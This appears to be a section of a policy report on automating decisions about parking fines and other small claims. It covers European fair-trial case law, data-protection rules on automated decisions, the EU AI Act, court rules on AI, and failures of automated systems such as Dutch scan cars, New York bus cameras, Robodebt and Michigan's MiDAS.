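In September 2007, Daniela Fartunova parked on a pavement near her work in Sofia, and her car was taken to the pound. She recovered it and wrote to the city's police director asking him not to penalise her. His deputy fined her 30 leva, about €15, and noted in the decision that Bulgarian law allowed no appeal to a court against fines below 50 leva.

In *Fartunova c. Bulgarie* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 6 because Fartunova could not challenge a €15 parking fine before a tribunal. The judges accepted that little was at stake, but held that the fine was still criminal in nature. They did not refund it because they could not speculate about how a Bulgarian court would have ruled, but they awarded €1,000 towards her legal costs.

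Under Article 6, a European state can simplify the hearing for a €15 fine, but it can't abolish the tribunal. This is quite different from the balancing test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, under which a small enough stake can justify very little procedure.

A motorist might now struggle to get such a case heard in Strasbourg, though. Bulgaria argued that Fartunova had suffered no significant disadvantage, which is a ground for turning a case away. The judges didn't have to decide whether that was true, because at that time they couldn't reject a case on that ground unless a national tribunal had properly considered it. An amendment to the Convention removed that condition in 2021. The right hasn't changed, and a British court would still have to apply it, but a government that denied people a tribunal over very small sums now has less reason to fear a ruling from Strasbourg.

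In *Jussila v. Finland* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights considered how far a state can simplify a hearing. Finnish tax officials had charged a car repairer a surcharge of 10% on his reassessed tax, roughly €300. He wanted an oral hearing so that he could question the tax inspector, but the Finnish courts refused. The European court held that the surcharge was a criminal charge, but that deciding it on paper was fair. The majority reasoned that some criminal cases carry little stigma and lie outside the "hard core" of criminal law, so the fair-trial guarantees need not apply to them in full. A dissenting opinion objected that it is difficult to draw such a distinction where a fair trial is concerned.

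Judges have since applied the approach in *Jussila* to minor traffic offences. It solidly supports deciding parking appeals on the documents, as adjudicators already do in most cases outside London, but its support for deciding them without a judge is much weaker. This is because *Jussila* was about what a tribunal must do for the parties, and Finland had provided a tribunal.

### A machine first and a person on appeal

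In *Öztürk*, the judges explicitly accepted Germany's system in principle. A state may let officials punish minor offences, to spare its courts millions of cases, as long as the person fined can challenge the decision before a tribunal that meets the requirements of Article 6. The official who issues the fine needn't be independent or impartial.

If a council officer who works for the body that collects the money can lawfully make the first decision, it's hard to see why Article 6 would forbid a program from making it. But the tribunal that hears appeals must have "full jurisdiction", meaning it can overturn the decision on the facts as well as the law. A court that could only check whether the council had followed its procedure would usually not be enough.

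No court seems to have ruled on a machine in this position, but how the principle applies is fairly clear for some arrangements, though not all.

| What the machine decides | Who can hear the case next | Probable result under Article 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The council's answer to an objection | An adjudicator, on facts and law | Acceptable |
| The parking appeal | A human adjudicator, who starts afresh on request | Acceptable |
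| The parking appeal | The High Court, by judicial review | Doubtful, because the judge doesn't normally find the facts again |
| A small claim over a private charge | A county court judge, if the loser gets permission to appeal | Doubtful, because the judge normally looks for errors and doesn't retry the case |
| Any of these | Nobody | A breach |

A ministry that replaced the adjudicator with a program would therefore also have to create a right to a full human rehearing. If most people who lost used that right, the ministry would save little.

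People must also be able to get the rehearing in practice. The European Court of Human Rights has allowed France to require a deposit before a driver appeals against a speeding fine, to discourage time-wasting appeals, so a charge isn't automatically unlawful. An appeal fee several times the fine, like Chicago's, would be much harder to defend.

When judges assess whether a review was good enough, they also consider how well the earlier stage protected the person. A council whose program matched keywords and sent stock refusals would therefore rely more on the adjudicator than one whose officers read the letters. Article 6 allows a poor first stage if a thorough second one follows, but that does little to help the great majority of people, who never appeal.

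This protection has a gap for pleas for leniency, where it would be most useful. The fridge driver may have only such a plea, and an adjudicator who favours leniency can do no more than recommend it. The European Court of Human Rights defines a tribunal as a body that gives binding decisions officials cannot alter, so no tribunal rules on his plea. He could argue that Article 6 entitles him to a tribunal's ruling, but he would probably lose, because he isn't disputing the contravention and the court has accepted penalties that a statute fixes in advance. A council that let a machine refuse leniency might well comply with Article 6, so objections to that practice need another legal basis.

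### Whether a machine could be the tribunal

Vos thinks a machine probably can't be an independent and impartial tribunal. He acknowledged in Sydney that some people disagree, but his view has good support in the case law. The Strasbourg guide describes a tribunal as a body of judges selected on merit, with both technical competence and moral integrity. It defines independence partly as a state of mind, in which a judge's moral integrity leads them to resist outside pressure. A language model might pass a test of competence, but it is hard to say what moral integrity would be in one.

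People who disagree with Vos can cite the same guide. It identifies a tribunal mainly by its function, which is to decide matters within its powers by applying rules of law after a set procedure, and a program could do that. The words about integrity come from a 2020 case that did not consider software and concerned an Icelandic judge whose appointment had broken the rules. A court that wanted to let machines decide cases could interpret the requirement according to its purpose, which was to stop ministers from influencing judgments through the choice of judges.

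But a machine fits that reading poorly too. Somebody has to buy the model, write its instructions and decide when to update it. A ministry or council with those powers could change thousands of results overnight, far more than a minister could by appointing one friendly judge. The Strasbourg court found a violation in the Icelandic case because a single judge had been appointed in serious breach of the rules. By analogy, a machine tribunal would need a statute that settled who chooses the model and who may alter it, and each new version might need something like an appointment process. Suppliers now replace their models every few months, so repeating that process would be a considerable burden.

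Vos also argues that, whatever Article 6 means, the right to a human judge is so deeply rooted in the British constitution that only legislation could remove it. He asks, but does not answer, whether such a law should keep a final appeal to a human judge in every case. If Parliament passed such a law, British judges could declare it incompatible with the Convention but could not strike it down, and Parliament would decide what to do next. A machine court might therefore operate for years while lawyers argued about whether it was a tribunal.

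Consent offers another route, because a person can waive the protection of Article 6. The waiver must be unequivocal, come with safeguards proportionate to what the person is giving up, and not conflict with an important public interest. It can be tacit, which is a looser standard than the fully informed consent Vos wants, but only if the person could reasonably have foreseen the consequences of her conduct. That is hard to show if she never opened the council's letter.

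A waiver can also be invalid if it was made under pressure. In 1980 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Belgian butcher who had paid to settle a pricing charge because the prosecutor would otherwise have closed his shop. Losing a £35 discount is a much milder threat, but if a council kept the discount open only for motorists who accepted the machine's decision, they could argue that they had been pressured too.

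Private car park operators might try to get drivers' consent through their signs, by making AI arbitration a term of the parking contract. In England that would almost certainly fail, because the Arbitration Act 1996 treats a clause that commits a consumer to arbitration as unfair when the claim is for £5,000 or less. Even when two businesses willingly agree to AI arbitration, Vos points out that the loser could ask a court not to enforce the machine's award on grounds of public policy.

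### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Data protection law deals with a narrower issue than Article 6. It governs whether an organisation may use someone's personal data to make a decision about them with no person involved, and it applies to a council's parking office as much as to a bank.

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Rejecting a motorist's objection to a fine has a legal effect, because it leaves the motorist liable to pay. The article makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person explicitly consents to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A national parliament can therefore permit automated parking decisions, as Germany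 has done for some administrative decisions. In April 2026 Vos told judges in Edinburgh that Article 22 "seemingly prevents" automated decisions about people's legal rights, which is a little too strong given these exceptions. A separate directive with a similar rule covers police forces that deal with criminal offences.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person send the final letter. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. When she asked about the score, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. On SCHUFA's argument, nobody would have had to explain the refusal, because the lender didn't know how the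 score worked and the agency wouldn't have counted as the decision-maker.

Suppose a program scores each objection from 0 to 100 and council officers refuse nearly everything below 20. Even if an officer signs each letter, the score probably counts as the decision under the SCHUFA ruling. The same argument could apply to a draft refusal that officers almost always send unchanged. The report's distinction between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions therefore has some legal force in the EU, and how a decision is classified depends on what officers do with the output.

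### The UK's replacement for Article 22

The UK kept Article 22 after Brexit but has now replaced it with section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which generally allows automated decisions if the organisation supplies safeguards. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought several of the Act's provisions into force on 5 February 2026, and a table in Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lists section 80 among them. Few people outside the field seem to have noticed. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* mentions the "minimal notice", and as late as August Vos still cited Article 22 as a source of uncertainty in the UK.

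The new rules cover "significant" decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly significant effect, made without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. That intervention can come after the decision, so on this law alone, a council could let a program refuse the driver who had typed her old number plate, as long as the council told her what had happened and an officer looked at the case if she asked.

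An officer who signs a decision without reading it is presumably not meaningfully involved, although the courts have yet to say how much reading is enough. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. British judges may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) notes that the permissive approach doesn't extend to special category data, which includes information about a person's health, religion or ethnic origin. A program can decide on the basis of such data only with explicit consent, or where a contract or law provides for the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. The restriction on health data could affect a large share of the difficult cases.

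The fridge driver's letter describes his father's collapse, so it contains health data about somebody else, and he can't obviously consent on his father's behalf. The council might argue that the parking regulations authorise the decision and that enforcing them serves a substantial public interest, but it would be safer to send the letter to an officer. Many pleas for leniency mention an illness, a disability or a hospital visit. To follow the rule, a council would need a program that recognises those letters and stops, which is fairly easy for a language model but hard for a keyword search.

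Complying with data protection law doesn't give a council the power to automate. *Pintarich* would still leave doubt about whether an automatic refusal counts as considering an objection. A short amendment to the parking regulations would remove that doubt, and a cautious council would wait for one.

### Courts under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, but it does not apply to courts or councils in England. The Act classes certain uses by courts as high-risk and lists them in Annex III. Vos attributes the classification to Article 14, which instead requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The annex covers systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a particular case, as well as similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. It does not cover purely administrative help, such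 as removing names from judgments.

Much of the automation discussed in this report may fall outside the AI Act. A council's parking department is not a judicial authority, so a program that answers objections there would probably not be high-risk under this heading. A simple rule-based program may not even count as an AI system, because the Act's definition isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act might therefore not apply even if a faulty bus-lane rule in such a program penalised thousands of drivers.

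*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) sets out what Article 14 requires for high-risk systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop the system. The organisation using the system must give this job to trained staff with enough authority. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, stresses that the overseer must have these abilities and that merely having a person present is not enough. Similarly, under European Commission draft guidelines that were open for comment until June 2026, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't in fact overturn its output.

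None of this bans machine judges. Recital 61, in the Act's explanatory preamble, comes closest. It states that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals do not create duties by themselves. A government that wanted to let a machine decide small claims could argue that officials who monitored the system and could switch it off were providing the oversight that Article 14 requires. The recital is strong evidence against that reading, and Article 6 of the Convention would still apply.

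The high-risk duties for courts were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. A court that buys a system before then should probably write the Article 14 requirements into the contract, because adding an effective override to a product designed without one will be expensive.

### Convictions and judgments without a judge

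The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 already provides for automatic online convictions in one kind of criminal case. A defendant who is offered one can plead guilty on a website and accept a fixed penalty, and the system then convicts her without a magistrate looking at the case.

This procedure covers only offences that ministers have named in regulations, that only magistrates try, and that cannot lead to prison. When the bill was before Parliament, the government proposed to start with travelling on a train or tram without a ticket and fishing with an unlicensed rod. The defendant must be an adult or a company and must choose the procedure after seeing what the penalty will be. Anyone who wants to deny the offence or explain the circumstances to a magistrate can refuse it. A magistrates' court can set aside a conviction that appears unjust.

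Ministers don't appear to have brought the scheme into force, so it shows what Parliament will accept but not how such a system works in practice. The machine also has no dispute to decide, because the defendant has already admitted the offence and the law has fixed the penalty.

The danger is that someone may plead guilty without explaining what happened. A passenger whose phone died with a valid ticket on it might do so because she couldn't show the ticket, and end up with a criminal conviction, when a two-line explanation would have led the prosecutor to drop the case. The council's discount for early payment can similarly lead a motorist to pay a penalty she doesn't owe, but she doesn't get a conviction.

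County courts have entered judgments without a judge for much longer. If a parking company sues for £170 and the driver doesn't respond in time, the company can ask for judgment by default, and the court normally grants it without examining whether the driver owed the money. The driver can apply to have it set aside. As with the online conviction, the court can do without a judge because there is no dispute, although silence is much weaker evidence of that than a guilty plea.

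### Rules that keep the decision with judges

Courts in several countries have made rules about AI, generally without waiting for legislation. Brazil's rules are among the most detailed, and its courts have a strong motive to automate. Briggs puts their backlog at about 80 million cases and cites a study which found that Brazilian judges average nine decisions every working day.

Resolution 615, which Brazil's National Council of Justice adopted in March 2025, allows judges to use language models as support but not as autonomous decision-makers. It gives strong preference to the tools that courts provide. Judges may use a commercial subscription instead, but only after training, and they generally may not use it with confidential documents. They also take full personal responsibility for the result. Briggs notes that there is no equivalent liability for the approved tools. This may encourage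 judges to use the safer systems, but also to check them less.

A Brazilian judge can choose whether to mention in a decision that she used AI, but the court's internal system must record it automatically. An auditor could therefore find out how often judges used AI, while the person who lost a case might never know that the judge had used it. This rule falls short of the complete openness Briggs wants.

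In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala in India went further and barred judges in the state's district courts from using AI to reach findings, orders or judgments under any circumstances. Its policy also requires courts to keep records of the uses it permits. The ban makes no exception for small cases, so these judges could not let software decide even a traffic fine, however good the software was.

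The guidance for judges in England and Wales, reissued in October 2025, is looser. Under it, judges are personally responsible for what they produce and should check anything an AI tool gives them before relying on it. They must not enter private or confidential information into a public chatbot. Within those limits, they can use AI for substantial help. Briggs mentions a tax tribunal judge, McNall, who stated in a 2025 decision that he had used AI in producing it.

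This guidance is an instruction from senior judges to their colleagues. They could rewrite it without a vote in Parliament, but they could not use it to abolish the right to a human judge. It also seems not to cover most parking cases, because councils' joint committees, not the senior judiciary, are responsible for the parking tribunals, and council officers are not judges. A motorist who wants to stop a program from refusing her objection would have to rely on the parking regulations and data protection rules, and then on her appeal to an adjudicator.

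## What existing automated systems have done

Companies and governments have used computers to settle small matters for decades, mostly without language models. Their success is hard to judge because operators usually publish how many cases their systems handle but rarely how many they get wrong. The systems differ in when a person gets involved. Some act alone unless somebody objects, others need an employee to confirm what a machine has found, and a few prepare drafts for a judge to sign.

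### eBay's 60 million disputes

Vos quotes eBay figures of 60 million disputes a year, with 90% settled without human intervention, but these are at least 16 years old. Both appear in *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads* (Rule, 2010), the slides for a talk in Washington. Colin Rule ran online dispute resolution at eBay and its payment company PayPal at the time, so these are the company's own figures.

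His claim was also narrower than Vos's. In the slides, he credits software with "resolving" 90% of the disputes and adds that most cases ended amicably. Rule (2017), in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, explains how. A buyer who was worried about a parcel after four days might learn that deliveries from the seller's area took seven days on average, and wait. If there was a real problem, online forms helped the buyer and seller negotiate. eBay or PayPal decided the case only if the negotiation failed. Neither of Rule's accounts gives the number of disputes a program decided against somebody's wishes or mentions Vos's 24-hour limit.

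eBay's process for unpaid items came closest to a machine judge. If a seller reported that a buyer hadn't paid, the buyer had seven days to pay, say that he already had, or refuse. The seller could then end the discussion and give the buyer a "strike", and a buyer who collected too many strikes too quickly lost his account. The system automatically granted every buyer's first appeal, without telling buyers that it would, so employees read only second appeals. Since 98% of appeals were against a first strike, millions of cases produced only a few thousand appeals for people to read each year.

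A council could likewise cancel a motorist's first penalty whenever she objects, but each cancellation would cost it up to £70, whereas a cancelled strike cost eBay almost nothing. The eBay rule also worked because buyers didn't know about it. A public authority would probably have to publish such a rule, and then nearly everybody would object once.

Rule's most useful lesson for parking may be how to prevent disputes. eBay noticed many disputes over who should pay to return an item, so it made sellers state their return terms in the listing. Disputes about returns fell by almost 30% in the next quarter. A parking app that asked drivers to confirm their number plate before paying would prevent some of councils' current wrong-plate disputes.

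eBay did let algorithms decide some contested cases. ChannelX's *Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes* (2015) quotes the company as saying that they followed the same process as its customer service staff, who would have reached the same outcome. eBay offered no test of this. Sellers who commented on the article complained that they lost within a minute or so whatever the evidence, but anonymous complaints from people who lost can't show whether the decisions were wrong. Rule himself concedes that users rarely saw eBay as impartial, and he isn't a neutral witness either, since by 2017 he was running a company that sold dispute resolution software.

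### Dutch traffic fines

The Netherlands has used automated decisions on a comparable scale, and the state enforces them. The Mulder Act moved most minor traffic offences out of the criminal courts around 1990. When a speed camera records a speeding car, a computer reads the plate, looks up the owner and calculates the fine, and a central collection bureau posts it. The bureau sends out roughly eight million traffic fines a year, including those that police officers initiate. An owner who disagrees can appeal to the public prosecutor and then to a court.

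Speeding suits automation because the evidence is a measurement and the penalty comes from a table. The worst problems have come from collecting unpaid fines, as they did in Ferguson. For many years an unpaid Dutch fine rose by half after the first reminder and then doubled, so €100 became €300. The state could also ask a judge for permission to detain someone who didn't pay. In 2015 the Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the state for detaining people who couldn't afford their traffic fines.

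### The Estonian robot judge that never existed

Estonia often appears in lists of countries with machine judges because of a mistaken news report. In March 2019, Wired magazine reported that the Estonian justice ministry had asked the government's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a "robot judge" for small claims. Others repeated the story, including the World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019).

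The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) calls the Wired article misleading and says the public sector never had a project, or even an ambition, to develop an AI judge. The law firm Ellex's *Robot judge* also reports that Estonia does not use AI judges.

The ministry did describe a plan to automate payment orders, a simple procedure for creditors who expect no dispute over a debt. A debtor who objects can take the matter to an ordinary court. In 2022 court officials still ran the procedure, using software that tracked deadlines and generated and sent the documents. There were 45,566 applications for payment orders in 2020, compared with 33,658 other civil cases, according to the courts' yearbook, as cited by NJORD, another law firm.

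Payment orders are a reasonable candidate for automation because, as with England's judgments by default, nobody has to weigh competing accounts. But they are a poor precedent for a machine that decides who is right, since the machine's part would end as soon as the debtor disputed the claim. The Estonian government says it never had an AI court project, so pointing to Estonia is a weak defence of a proposed AI court.

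### Scan cars in the Netherlands

Dutch councils also use camera-equipped scan cars, which check up to 1,200 parked vehicles an hour, to help fine drivers for unpaid parking. *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), is the most detailed public study of any such system. The authority collected figures from nine councils and scaled them up to the roughly 40 larger towns and cities that use scan cars.

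A scan car photographs each vehicle, reads the plate and checks it against a national register of parking payments and permits. If it finds a match, it deletes the data. Otherwise it sends the pictures to an enforcement officer, who decides whether to impose a fine. The authority estimates that the cars make 250 to 375 million scans a year and that councils issue three to five million fines as a result.

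Councils cancel about 10% of these fines after an objection. The authority expects the true share of wrongful fines to be higher, because some people pay them without objecting. Press reports put the number of wrongful fines at around 500,000 a year. At the usual €78.80 each, they would come to about €39 million a year before refunds.

DutchNews' *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026) attributes these errors to the machines, but an officer approved every one of the fines. The estimate also includes some fines that were not mistakes, because a few councils counted fines they had cancelled for other reasons. The authority had too little data to compare scan cars with officers on foot, so the study doesn't show whether the old system made fewer errors.

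The camera usually reads the plate correctly. The main problem is that a still photograph taken from a moving car leaves out much of what an officer on the pavement might notice, such as somebody unloading or a disabled badge on the dashboard. Officers who check the images in an office see only the pictures and some details about the car. AT5, a local broadcaster, reported that they got through tens of images a minute.

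Four of the nine councils made the decision entirely from an office. Three sent someone to look at the car if the pictures left a doubt, and two always sent someone. Sending someone only in doubtful cases seems a sensible compromise, provided the officer in the office notices which ones are doubtful.

The authority also explains how a system that is almost always right can still issue hundreds of thousands of wrongful fines. Suppose that scan cars make 370 million scans a year, one scan in 75 leads to a fine, and 0.2% of scans lead to a wrongful fine. A supplier could then say that the system is right about 99.8% of the time. But 740,000 of the roughly 4.9 million fines, or about 15%, would be wrongful.

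The authority wants councils to monitor this last percentage, known as the false discovery rate. It is the relevant number for someone who has just been fined, because the millions of drivers who were correctly not flagged don't make that person's fine any more likely to be correct. Councils can't calculate the rate from objections alone. They would also have to check a sample of uncontested fines. An English council could use the same method to find out how often motorists pay penalties they don't owe.

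### Fines that pile up before the first letter

Scan cars sped up parking enforcement but delayed notice to drivers. A driver who finds a ticket under the windscreen wiper learns of the problem the same day, whereas a fine sent by post arrives days later. The scan car may pass the parked car repeatedly before then.

One driver told his council that he had a new number plate. The council failed to record it properly, and he received nine wrongful fines and a wheel clamp in a short time. He had to object to each fine separately. One large city can clamp a driver's car if he has more than five unpaid fines. He then has 24 hours to pay them all, plus €158 for the clamp, or the city tows the car for another €461. The authority calculates that five fines on one day could in theory turn into a debt of €1,000 within three weeks.

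Most of the councils also demanded payment while they considered an objection. Only two of the nine were suspending the debt when the authority asked in January 2025, though a few more have started since. None of the nine told drivers in the letter that a scan car was involved. Six had outsourced the whole process, including answering objections, to a private company. Under English statutory guidance, parking authorities should answer objections themselves.

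Dutch councils have less reason than some American cities to fine people wrongly, because the law forbids them to earn more from parking fines than they spend on enforcement. Simple greed therefore can't explain their errors. A better explanation is that each step of the process works as designed but nobody is responsible for the result. The study prompted Schilder (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Schilder*, to ask Dutch ministers whether the number of wrongful fines pointed to a structural problem.

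### Bus cameras in New York

New York's buses carry cameras, made by Hayden AI, that detect vehicles blocking bus lanes and stops. When NBC New York published *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*, the cameras had led to more than 530,000 tickets since 2019. About 3,800 of these, on two routes, were mistakes.

More than 870 of the mistaken tickets went to legally parked vehicles. The bus lane on East 79th Street has gaps where people may park at certain times, but the software's map of the kerb omitted them. George Han, who parked there regularly, got three tickets on one day and about ten altogether. The transport authority, the MTA, issued the other mistaken tickets during the first 60 days of enforcement on the routes, when drivers should receive only warnings.

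Hayden's spokesman told The Public's Radio that the problems had nothing to do with the AI. He has a point, because the cameras apparently recognised the vehicles and their positions well enough. But it makes no difference to a driver whether the image recognition or the map was wrong. A city that buys a system for its image recognition still needs to test every step between taking the image and issuing the fine.

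The cost of such an error depends on how often the same person is ticketed. The City of New York's *MTA bus camera violations* lists fines of $50 for a first offence in 12 months, rising by $50 each time to a maximum of $250, so ten tickets in that period come to $2,000. The MTA cancelled all 3,800 tickets and promised to refund anyone who had paid.

The city's automated cameras produce more than 40,000 tickets a day, and the city says that a person reviews every one. Yet reviewers approved some of the wrongful tickets even though the photograph printed on them showed a legally parked car. The city declined to explain how this happened or to say how many reviewers it employs. At one minute a ticket, reviewing 40,000 tickets would take about 83 people working a full eight-hour shift, every day of the week. If the city employs far fewer, reviewers can do little more than glance at each picture.

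The 3,800 errors, 0.7% of the 530,000 tickets, are the mistakes that came to light on two routes after people like Han complained, so 0.7% is not an error rate. The MTA now lists 76 routes, and no one has published a check of a random sample from the others.

*SFMTA Approves $55 Million AI Camera System* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that San Francisco approved bus cameras in November 2026 and expects to process up to five times as many tickets. The forecast does not cover how many of those tickets will be correct. *LA couple fights $293 AI bus lane ticket* (Silva, 2026) reported the same month on a Los Angeles couple who say their dashcam shows them turning into a garage when the camera caught them. Nobody had yet ruled on their case.

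Human reviewers also can't catch an error in the amount of a fine if they check only the photograph. *Colorado Springs police issue refunds after speed camera software error doubles fines* (Sinton, 2026) reports that police had to refund drivers in September 2026 after a July software update by their supplier doubled fines. The photographs might not have revealed the error, since every one could have shown a speeding car.

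### Road and parking cameras in Australia

Several Australian states use AI to look for drivers holding phones or not wearing seatbelts. The AI filters out nearly all the images, and people check the rest before anyone gets a fine. The Queensland Audit Office reported in 2025 that the state's system had assessed more than 200 million images in a year, which led to just over 100,000 fines. The auditors were mainly worried that the transport department hadn't fully assessed the ethical risks. They examined how the department manages the system and did not measure how many fines were wrong.

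In 2023 Queensland admitted that it had wrongly given about 1,800 drivers double penalty points for seatbelt offences and had suspended more than 600 of them from driving. Someone had misapplied the rule about when a repeat offence counts double. This is the best-documented error in the state's camera system, and it had little to do with recognising phones or seatbelts. If lawmakers had looked only at the fine, a ban on machine decisions that could cost someone her licence would not have covered the cameras.

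Adelaide has a stricter check for parking. HeadTopics' *Adelaide Council Parking Fines Withdrawn At High Rate Amid Oversight Concerns*, which relies on Daily Mail reporting, reports that two members of staff must separately confirm each offence. The city still withdrew about one in four of the fines that motorists challenged after June 2024. That figure doesn't measure how well the cameras work, because it includes fines issued by officers on foot and fines cancelled out of leniency, for example in medical emergencies.

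The city replied that it had withdrawn fewer than 1% of the notices from its camera cars in the first three months of the 2026–27 financial year. That figure isn't directly comparable with the one in four, because it is a share of all notices rather than of challenged fines only.

### Drafts for a judge or arbitrator to sign

The systems that come closest to judging mostly prepare text for a person. Frankfurt's local court receives more than 10,000 claims a year from airline passengers over delayed and cancelled flights. European law fixes the compensation at €250, €400 or €600, mainly according to distance, so many judgments are nearly identical. A program called Frauke, which the state of Hesse developed with IBM, picks out details such as the flight number and the length of the delay. It also suggests passages from earlier judgments, but the judge decides the case and chooses which passages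 to use.

Like parking cases, flight claims combine a rule with a standard. Distance and delay are easy to look up, but an airline can avoid paying if it proves "extraordinary circumstances", and somebody has to judge whether a storm or a strike qualifies. The judge makes that decision when using Frauke, a prototype that Hesse tested in 2021 and 2022. Public accounts of Frauke describe its design but seldom include how much time judges saved or how often they corrected its suggestions.

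Taiwan planned to go further. In 2023 its Judicial Yuan, which runs the courts, announced a language model that would draft rulings in routine criminal cases of drink-driving and of helping fraudsters, for instance by lending them a bank account. Lawyers and reform groups objected, and the Judicial Yuan postponed its planned test of the model. These cases can end in prison, which makes them an odd choice for starting to use AI in rulings.

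Vos said in August 2026 that it wasn't clear whether the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator had a ceiling of $25,000 or $50,000. Either amount is far above a parking penalty, though small for a construction dispute. He also said it remained to be seen how popular such services would be. So far the association has announced a service, but there are no published results that another court could use to decide whether to copy it.

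China has probably used such tools more than any other country. In December 2022 its Supreme People's Court instructed judges to treat AI output only as a reference and not to let it replace their decisions. Some Chinese courts also have software that compares a draft judgment with similar cases and warns if it departs from them. This could catch careless mistakes, but it could also discourage judges from treating an unusual case differently, even though they have the legal power to do so, particularly if their superiors see the warnings and might hold them against the judge.

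A court that uses any of these systems could fairly easily gauge how carefully judges review drafts before signing them by recording how often they change a draft and how long they spend on it.

### Robodebt's averaging error

A simple calculation caused the largest known failure of an automated system in this field, Australia's Robodebt scheme. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and was used to find welfare overpayments. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office held yearly figures. The program divided a person's yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

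For example, a hypothetical worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in total. She then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting that she earned nothing. Under a simplified version of the rules, the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight. The first A$100 earned each fortnight doesn't reduce the benefit, and every dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents.

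| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What the program assumed she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$550 |
| Benefit due on the assumed earnings | She did not claim | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

The benefit due on A$1,000 is A$550 minus half of A$900, or A$100. Over 13 fortnights the program would calculate an overpayment of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, even though she owed nothing. In many cases the department also added a 10% recovery fee, which would bring her bill to A$6,435.

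Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but people on unemployment benefits are especially likely to have irregular incomes. Averaging could also miss real debts. Suppose another person claimed benefits all year, earned A$2,600 in a single fortnight and hid it. He should have received no benefit for that fortnight, so he owes A$550. Spread over the year, his earnings come to A$100 a fortnight, which is too little to reduce his benefit, so the program would not detect the debt.

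Department staff had used averages before, but they had usually asked employers for records as well. Under Robodebt, the department sent people a letter and left them to disprove the figure. Many had to find payslips from several years earlier, sometimes from employers that had closed. If they couldn't, or never saw the letter, the department used the average to calculate their debt.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. By then it had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, and had collected about A$750 million. It repaid the money, settled a class action and in 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023 and heard from the families of people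 who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan made a similar mistake but accused people of something more serious. In October 2013 its unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared people's benefit claims with the wages that employers reported. Employers reported wages by quarter, and the system could spread each quarter's total evenly over its 13 weeks. A worker who earned $7,800 in six weeks and then lost her job would seem to have earned $600 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks when she was unemployed.

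When the figures didn't match, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer used. One question was whether she had deliberately given false information. If she didn't reply within ten days, the system could find her guilty of fraud without anyone reviewing her case. She then owed the alleged overpayment plus a penalty of four times that amount, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 became a debt of $5,000, before 12% interest. The state could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

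Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which a mismatch between two numbers can't prove. The designers had in effect replaced a judgement about a person's honesty with a database lookup and a deadline. Using the same mismatch as a reason to ask a question would have done much less damage.

The agency reviewed its own findings after people sued it. An early check of 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone found that 93% were wrong, which is the figure people usually quote. The larger, full review found a slightly lower error rate.

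| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

MiDAS's error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, but they may have handled different kinds of cases, so we can't attribute the whole difference to them. Even with staff involved, the process wrongly accused people of fraud 44% of the time, which is unacceptable by any ordinary standard. Michigan stopped the fully automatic fraud findings in 2015 and agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to people it had harmed.

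### Why the errors lasted

In almost all of these failures, a person had stated a fairly simple rule wrongly or left part of it out. People forgot the parking spaces on East 79th Street, misread Queensland's rule on repeat offences, and treated a yearly average as fortnightly income. None of these mistakes required advanced AI, and a better model following the same instructions would not have prevented them. So the rule-based programs that seem safest for parking can also fail badly.

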